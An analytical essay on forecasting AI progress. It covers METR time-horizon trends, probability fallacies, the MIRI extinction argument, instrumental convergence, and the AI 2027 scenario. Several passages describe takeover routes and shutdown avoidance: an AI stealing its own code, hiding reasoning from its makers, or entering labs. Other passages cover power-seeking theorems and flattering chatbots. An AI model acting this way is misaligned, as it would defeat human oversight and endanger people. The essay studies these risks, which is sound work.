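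METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average out at two. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

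p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be six minutes. Elo ratings use the same kind of curve, with another player in place of the task.

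### Which doubling time?

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and refitted the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

METR extended the tasks again in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is now about a work week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

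If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T months. The table starts from one work week in November 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 11 work weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 64 work weeks, more than a working year |
| 3.6 months | about 100-fold | about two working years |
| 89 days | about 290-fold | almost six working years |

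These rates come from overlapping data, and they differ mostly because forecasters start the trend line at different dates. A more recent start picks up a real change of pace sooner but leaves fewer models to fit. One forecaster describes this choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might be faster, the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by November the horizon was near 40.

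A wrong starting level throws off a forecast less than a wrong doubling time. If METR's time horizons are all ten times too long, every date on the trend line should be 3.3 doublings later, which is 13 months at the four-month rate and 23 months at the seven-month rate. That delay is the same however far ahead the forecast goes, while the error from a wrong doubling time keeps growing.

### How wrong the measurements could be

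METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability. Human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The times for the other 26 were estimates, and METR found that about one estimate in five was off by more than a factor of four.

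Fitting the curve adds further errors. When a METR researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing them shortened the horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to about seven hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours as illegitimate.

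In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. A bias that made all the times too long by the same factor wouldn't change the growth rate, but one that increased with task length would, and the thin evidence on long tasks makes that hard to rule out. I trust the direction of METR's trend, and the claim that horizons double at least once every seven months, much more than the difference between 3.6 and 4.3 months.

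### The log-scale error

Choosing a scale matters as much as choosing a starting date. Todd traces some of his low forecasts to not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who has seen only the first rise, to 4%, and who thinks in percentage points would expect two more points every six months, and so would forecast a score of 10% at the end of the two years.

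On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so steady doubling makes a straight line. Test scores cannot keep doubling because they stop at 100%. Near the top, the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) work better. Going from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles them too.

As the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 94%, the odds of a correct answer doubled about five times between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about four and a half times in the next nine months or so. Four of the first five doublings came at once, with OpenAI's o3. A forecaster following the test month by month would have seen a jump and then a slow year, even though the totals for the two periods look like a fairly steady trend that sped up a little.

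Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A test can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so nobody can tell from it whether "true" ability is growing exponentially. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. I think he is right about ability in general, but his objection has less force when the goal is only to predict the next score, because a forecaster can pick whatever scale has made past scores easiest to extend and check it against new results.

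METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fit its data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects the S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Small differences in the data also produce very different ceilings when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part.

### From test tasks to real work

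METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. The November update also included work that calls for judgement, in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

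In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with records of real work inside AI companies. He found that agents could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend gave estimates 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each project and may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would amount to five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, but Naam argues that it is widening.

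In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating these as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and applying METR's curve gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

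The calculation suggests that agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. But four percentages are thin evidence, and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. A planner who wants to know when AI could do a job without supervision should probably follow the 80% horizon on real work, which has grown far more slowly than the one in the famous chart.

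### Why a trend can outlast its methods

Nobody in 2019 could have listed the techniques behind the systems of 2026, yet the horizon kept doubling. A plausible reason is that steady growth in chips, money and researchers keeps producing new methods as old ones run out, and outsiders can see those inputs growing. Sarma and colleagues, in their review, count three kinds of evidence as having real predictive value:

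- trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware
- investment, because investors lose money if they are wrong
- scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the size of a training run and the quality of the model it produces

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

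Chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024, while time horizons have grown faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers one explanation, which is that companies began putting much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. A company that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips, but after that it can increase it only as fast as its total computing power grows. The post therefore predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

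Another explanation is that AI now speeds up its own development. The main evidence is the 11-week study mentioned earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

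The trend also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds models that Anthropic has not released. If AI is doing much of the research, outsiders can no longer see one of the most important inputs, and a trend fitted to public data will tend to lag behind actual progress.

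### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, whose result on prediction came up earlier, has used growth in inputs to forecast AI for longer than almost anyone. Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes a chart in which he put the most likely date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the mid-2020s and the average of his estimates near 2028. According to *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Legg took his reasoning from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that he read in 2001. He expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If they did, and nothing like a nuclear war happened, he thought AGI should follow.

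When asked in 2023, Legg stuck to a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

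The date in Legg's forecast has not arrived, and a 50% forecast will score the same whatever happens. People also remember it partly because it now looks good, while many others from the same years are no longer discussed. But Legg has hardly had to change it, which does count in its favour. The median answer in the AI Impacts surveys moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, while Legg's stayed about the same even after language models arrived, which his argument had never mentioned.

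### When the measure runs out

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems that would challenge research mathematicians. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Better systems can no longer score noticeably higher, so someone who saw only a chart of the scores could think progress had stopped even if it had continued. METR had the same problem with its January tasks and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

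Harder tests can extend a trend measured in human working time only while people can be timed on the tasks. Timing a task that takes a year means paying someone for a year, and a task that no human has completed has no human time. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for generations without solving it, so OpenAI's solution cannot be assigned a number of human hours. Combining short tasks does not help either. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Once systems regularly do what people cannot, forecasters will need other measures, such as the cost of a result or the time saved on a project.

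### Sudden changes under a smooth average

A trend can also hold for an average while individual abilities change abruptly. In 2020 OpenAI reported that a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version, about 13 times larger, got about 80%. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in a 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending smaller models' results.

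Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model must get all of them right to score a point. If its accuracy on each digit is p, its chance of a correct answer is p⁵:

- at 50% accuracy per digit, it gets 3% of answers right
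- at 80%, it gets 33%
- at 95%, it gets 77%

When a model gets credit for an arithmetic answer only if every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden leap in the score. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) gave partial credit instead, many of the leaps turned into smooth curves.

Some sudden jumps in ability come from how a test is scored, but others are real. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some abilities stays at the level of guessing until a model's general error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that giving small models extra training on a task can sometimes reveal whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power will be able to do it. Forecasters can therefore predict some of the real jumps if they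 know which ability to test.

A smooth curve for partial credit may not reassure a planner. Four correct digits of a five-digit code don't open a safe, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. METR's averages also combine many abrupt changes on individual tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, was tested on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon gives a fair idea of how many such tasks the next model will complete but not which ones, so a planner worried about one dangerous ability needs to test for it directly.

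### When the inputs stop growing

Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year grows almost 100-fold in five years. Better chips would provide some of that growth, but companies would have to pay for the rest, and investors may stop funding them if the returns disappoint. Wars, electricity shortages or a breakdown in the chip supply could also interrupt the growth.

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI progress. Legg said in September that a proposal by Dario Amodei to slow the release of leading models without pausing it was "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. A curve fitted to past results can't account for such a decision, so a forecaster has to estimate its probability separately.

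If spending stopped growing in 2027, progress would probably slow but not stop. The chips already sold would keep running, and researchers, with AI's help, would keep finding better ways to use them. How much it slowed would depend on how much recent progress came from extra computing power and how much from better ideas, which METR and the economists have not settled.

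## General arguments and detailed scenarios

A trend line names no companies, methods or events, so it makes few claims that could separately turn out wrong. Every detail that a forecaster adds is one more. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A can happen without B, but "A and B" cannot happen without A. The forecast that AI will do most office work by 2035 is therefore at least as likely as the forecast that it will do so after an American company builds a model that designs its own successors.

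People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in a 1983 article that included an experiment on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky describes a similar experiment, in which 68% of people thought that President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut other spending than to support unwed mothers.

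The invasion of Poland made the break in relations easier to imagine by supplying a cause. Details in stories about AI work the same way. A reader who doubts that AI could be dangerous may find a story quite believable if it includes a company, a laboratory and a stolen password, although each detail makes the story less likely.

A scenario's probability can fall quickly as uncertain steps are added. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if each step has a 95% chance, the whole scenario has only about a 60% chance.

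### When multiplying misleads

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. He listed six stages, gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and multiplied the probabilities. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump won the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the case to illustrate an error that Yudkowsky named. A low estimate in August may have been reasonable, but the 50% for each of the last two stages almost certainly was not.

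Multiplying the probabilities is correct so long as each one takes the earlier steps as given, but it is hard to imagine those steps as having happened. A candidate who has survived four stages has revealed a good deal about himself and the voters, yet a forecaster in August tends to picture him at the fifth stage as he looks in August.

A made-up case shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a forecaster thinks two kinds of world equally likely. In one, each of ten steps has a 99% chance, and in the other each has a 61% chance. Any single step then has an 80% chance, but all ten together have

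½ × 0.99¹⁰ + ½ × 0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

which is four times the 11% that she would get by multiplying 80% ten times. Once nine steps have succeeded, she should give the tenth more than 98%, because nine successes in a row hardly ever happen in the second world.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so anyone who wants a claim to look unlikely can keep splitting it into more parts. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, takes a claim whose true probability is 90% and divides it into 24 parts. Each part would need a probability of about 99.6% for the product to be 90%. Someone who cautiously said 95% for each would get 29%.

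Silver's list also included a stage that Trump did not need. Trump won enough delegates before the convention, so the contested convention Silver had expected never took place. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of successive steps should therefore ask at each step whether the outcome could happen without it.

In a well-known 2021 estimate of AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that building powerful, goal-directed AI would be feasible by 2070, and got roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Splitting the question up is useful because it lets critics say exactly where they disagree, but the product is also worth comparing with a direct estimate of the overall risk.

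### Many routes to one end

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, agreed with critics that the usual story of an AI takeover is over-specified. In that story, a research group builds an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people, escapes and seizes power. Sotala responded by collecting alternatives. An AI might not need to escape, because its owners could release it for profit, out of desperation, or because they trusted it. Its official role might be only to advise a company, but its advice could be so good that no employee dared to overrule it. It also would not need to be better than people at everything, if it were good enough at cyberattacks or at designing diseases.

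In one of his scenarios, companies and governments hand over one function after another to AI until they depend on it and cannot take back control. In another, many fairly weak AI systems strike early despite a poor chance of success, because each expects a stronger rival to strike first if it waits.

An outcome can be likely even when each route to it is unlikely. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that this reasoning has its own version of Silver's mistake. Someone who slightly overestimates each route and lists enough of them can make almost any outcome look likely. Often people skip the calculation and just say that there are many ways it could happen.

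Routes can also share a requirement. If all ten work only when the AI's goals conflict with people's, and the chance of that is 20%, the chance that at least one route succeeds cannot exceed 20%, however many such routes a writer adds. Most of Sotala's routes share that requirement, so his list is better evidence that a hostile AI could succeed than that an AI would be hostile.

### Easy and hard calls

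Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely on a structural forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish "hard calls", such as dates and methods, from "easy calls". Quirk quotes their main illustrations in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but the cube will have melted.

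*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to predict how a superintelligence would defeat us but easy to predict that it could. The book also makes the much stronger claim that if anyone builds one with anything like present techniques, everyone will die. This is like predicting that a grandmaster will beat a club player, with humanity in the club player's position.

Physicists can be sure that the ice cube will melt because they know something about all the paths its molecules could take. Almost every arrangement of the molecules with the right total energy is one in which the ice has melted. Similarly, any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a negligible chance, but the odds are more than a billion to one that the number of heads will lie between 400 and 600. This calculation assumes that the coins are fair and land independently. If someone may have weighted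 all of them in the same unknown way, the number of heads could be almost anything, and tossing more coins would not help.

A forecaster who doesn't know which path events will take can be confident about the outcome only if they know how the possible paths are distributed. The book's critics mostly doubt that anyone knows this about superintelligent AI.

### Is the end state known?

The book's claim is itself a conjunction. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, separate it into four parts:

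- companies can reach superintelligence with current techniques
- its goals will not be compatible with human survival
- it will overpower human attempts to control it
- the first fatal failure will be final, with no usable warning

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* puts MIRI's estimate of the probability of extinction at around 95–99%. If the argument has four parts that must all be true, their probabilities must average about 98.7%, each given the ones before it, to reach 95%. This leaves little room for doubt about any part, though it doesn't refute the estimate, since the parts may well be strongly linked.

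The second part has attracted the most criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers and do not understand the result. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children and produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. They think an AI would similarly end up with strange goals, and that hardly any strange goal is best served by keeping people alive. If so, we can predict the outcome without knowing the AI's exact goals, just as we can in the molecule example without knowing what each molecule will do.

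That step assumes that the goals are spread widely over everything an AI could want. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, notes that companies train today's systems on human writing, and that the systems' misbehaviour so far has had understandable motives. For example, some chatbots flatter people into dependence because flattery keeps people using the product. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Human text and human testing may have shifted the odds of which goals an AI ends up with, and nobody knows by how much.

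Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want anything, but later reported some evidence against that view. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would get the author punished. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When Anthropic said instead that a good grade would get the author punished, the figure fell to 3%. The models seem to have something like a preference for sparing others punishment, though this is a familiar human preference rather than an alien one.

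On the third part, Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap AI monitors could read an advanced system's output for signs of plotting, and billions of other AI agents might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people will not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents could side with each other. Their answer makes the third part depend heavily on the second.

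The fourth part depends on whether people get more than one attempt. Collier thinks the book's certainty requires AI to jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it, so that nothing learned from earlier systems applies, and she counts just two sentences on the jump in the book's introduction. Yudkowsky has replied that his case does not need such a jump. In the dialogue about multiple stages, the character who speaks for his side says two dozen things will change once people can no longer correct AI, and engineers will not get all of them right the first time. The other character asks why these should count as separate gambles, since a program that makes pictures has to get hands, birds and colours right, and one training method turned out to handle them together.

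In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that present safety research may well be insufficient, but he sees no case for being so confident that it is. He suggests that the risk of an AI takeover is between 1% and 40%, and favours many partial measures over a worldwide halt.

Collier also objects that MIRI reached the same conclusion in 2006, when Yudkowsky expected people to write AI by hand. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a structural forecast should still hold when the method of building AI changes. But if the conclusion does not depend on how engineers build AI, the chapters about current methods add little support for it.

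Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once wrongly expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, puts the risk below 25%, and thinks it hard to choose honest probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade.

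The general argument supports a risk of roughly that size or larger, and the critics' objections do not reduce it to near zero, but the argument does not make extinction an easy call. Quirk, who doubts that an AI would certainly use its power against us, takes from the book the more modest and much more defensible claim that it is not an easy call that everything will be fine.

### Common means to different ends

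A forecaster who does not know what an AI will want may still be able to predict some of what it will do. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would use some of the same means. A thought experiment on Arbital describes finding a huge alien machine. We might recognise its pipes and superconducting cables as ways of moving material and energy without knowing what the machine was for.

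In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in 2012. He reasoned that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these aims because they raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

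Alex Turner and four colleagues put part of this into a theorem in 2021. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest total reward that an agent can expect from s onwards, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before (γ is between 0 and 1). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises the theorem as showing that the best policies for random goals tend to move to high-power states in a wide class of environments. The exact assumptions matter:

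- The world has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action.
- The agent's goal is a reward for each state, and it acts in the best possible way for that goal.
- The options open after one action include a copy of the options open after another, with the states relabelled.
- "Tend to" refers to what happens when the rewards trade places among the states. Whatever mix of goals one starts from, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

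Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or go through a door to a room that leads to three other final states. It cares only about which final state it reaches, and one of the four has the highest reward. Across all the ways of assigning these four rewards to the states, each state has the highest reward equally often, so going through the door is best in three-quarters of the cases. With 99 final states behind the door, it is best in 99% of them.

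The theorem does not show that the AI systems companies build will avoid being switched off. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and nobody has shown that training produces optimal agents. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that need not be optimal, provided that changes to their settings can redirect them towards other outcomes. The extension does not establish which settings training will produce. A developer who reliably rewards a system for shutting down on request is deliberately choosing one of the rare rewards that favour shutdown.

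### Objections to convergence

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gave an imaginary agent random desires and asked which choices standard decision theory would favour. He found that the agent tended to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose options that gave it more choices later. It tended to avoid chance because standard decision theory values a gamble at the average of its possible results, and averages are seldom extreme, so the best of several options is more often a certain one. Gallow found no tendency towards any of the other goals on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

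The tendencies can also conflict, for example when the choice that opens up the most options is a gamble. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow said he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision. He thought critics should object to his way of spreading probability over desires, and he invited them to propose a better one. The dispute over the book also depends on this choice, because a claim about "most goals" has no meaning until someone specifies how to count them.

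Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but thought it might predict little. Which of two options brings more power often depends on the agent's goal. For example, control of a bank is more useful than control of a radio station to an agent that needs money, but less useful to one that needs an audience. Tarsney thought the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve nearly any goal.

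Bostrom also infers that an agent will try to get what would help it, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges that inference. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their plans, but few set out to become one, because the attempt would demand a lot and probably fail. Similarly, an AI might not seek power until it was strong enough to expect success, which agrees with Tarsney's conclusion.

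Even the claim that agents will tend to preserve their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* summarises an argument that rationality does not require them to. On this argument, once an agent has given up a goal, not pursuing it is no longer a failure. The obvious reply is that before giving up the goal, the agent can foresee that the goal will go unmet, and so has a reason to prevent the change.

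Despite these objections, instrumental convergence still supports a general but conditional forecast. Planners should expect an AI system's incentive to grab resources to grow with its chances of success, but should not expect every system to do so. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a strong one will behave.

### Two detailed scenarios

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the future. He wrote a history of 2022 as realistically as he could, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued this way to 2026. Each year was conditional on the ones before, as the multiplication rule of probability requires.

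The account appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Its admirers and the website of his next scenario credit it with foreseeing models that reason in written steps, training runs that cost $100 million and American limits on chip exports to China. But he predicted that AI would reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and Meta's program Cicero had already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also wrote at length about AI propaganda dividing the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than he predicted.

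His best predictions mostly follow from a structural forecast that companies would keep spending more on the same kind of model. People still discuss this scenario, like Legg's forecast, partly because it did well.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an invented company called OpenBrain that builds a series of AI agents, one of which China steals. In the scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down and keep control.

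The scenario put the top company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Todd points out that Anthropic's was then around $65 billion, over 70% more. He also reports its authors' estimate that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and he counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. If that pace stayed constant from April 2025, the programming milestone would arrive between about May 2027 and the end of that year, and superintelligence between early 2028 and early 2029.

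The title *AI 2027* is easy to misread as a best estimate. Kokotajlo and his coauthors chose the most likely year, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The next month his group published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its April model had.

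A physicist who blogs as titotal had attacked the April model in June 2025. In one of its main versions, AI's time horizon doubles again and again, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for N doublings is then

10 × D × (1 − 0.9^N)

where D is the length of the first. However many doublings are left, the total cannot exceed ten times D, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If D is four months, a goal ten doublings away takes 26 months and a goal 40 doublings away takes 39. The second system starts a billion times further back and arrives about a year later. Under ordinary doubling it would need ten more years. A model like this produces nearly the same date whatever AI can do today, which leaves the evidence with little work to do. The authors accepted some of these criticisms.

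Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to a different part. In the ending where AI wins, its abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improve, though the same technology should help people detect diseases and secure computers. Kraus has the same complaint about the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Europe already had an AI law when the book came out, whether or not that law is adequate, and Kraus thinks such assumptions are even less plausible in a world with an AI as capable as Sable.

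### What detail is good for

Kraus could make that complaint only because the story was specific. A sentence such as "a superintelligence would find a way" has no details to check for consistency. The writer of a story has to work out who is testing the AI, what the police think is happening and why nobody shuts the AI down, and a writer who can't has found a flaw in the general argument or in the story.

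The same details help people who want to prevent the takeover. Sable steals its own code, hides its reasoning in a language its makers cannot read, and gets into biology laboratories. Kraus sees each of these steps as a chance to make a takeover harder, through better security at AI companies and laboratories and more caution from researchers about warning signs such as the unreadable language. These measures would help against many other scenarios, so it hardly matters that this one will not happen as written.

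Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They choose situations that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with. Sarma and colleagues warn against the temptation to prepare mostly for comfortable ones.

Details also let others check a forecast. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, complain that people who agree that AI "is going to change everything" may have completely different changes in mind. The $38 billion figure was wrong, but anyone can see by how much and in which direction, and can ask what the forecasters misunderstood about the demand for AI.

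A scenario becomes dangerous when a plan depends on it being true. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier traces this proposal to their belief that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Counting chips would help much less if the danger came through Sotala's gradual handover, in which companies and governments come to depend on many ordinary systems. A government that had prepared only for *AI 2027* would be watching for one leading company and a theft by China, and could overlook a slower loss of control in its own ministries. Planners can base policies that work across many futures on structural forecasts alone, and use scenarios to test them.

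## Deferring to a better judge

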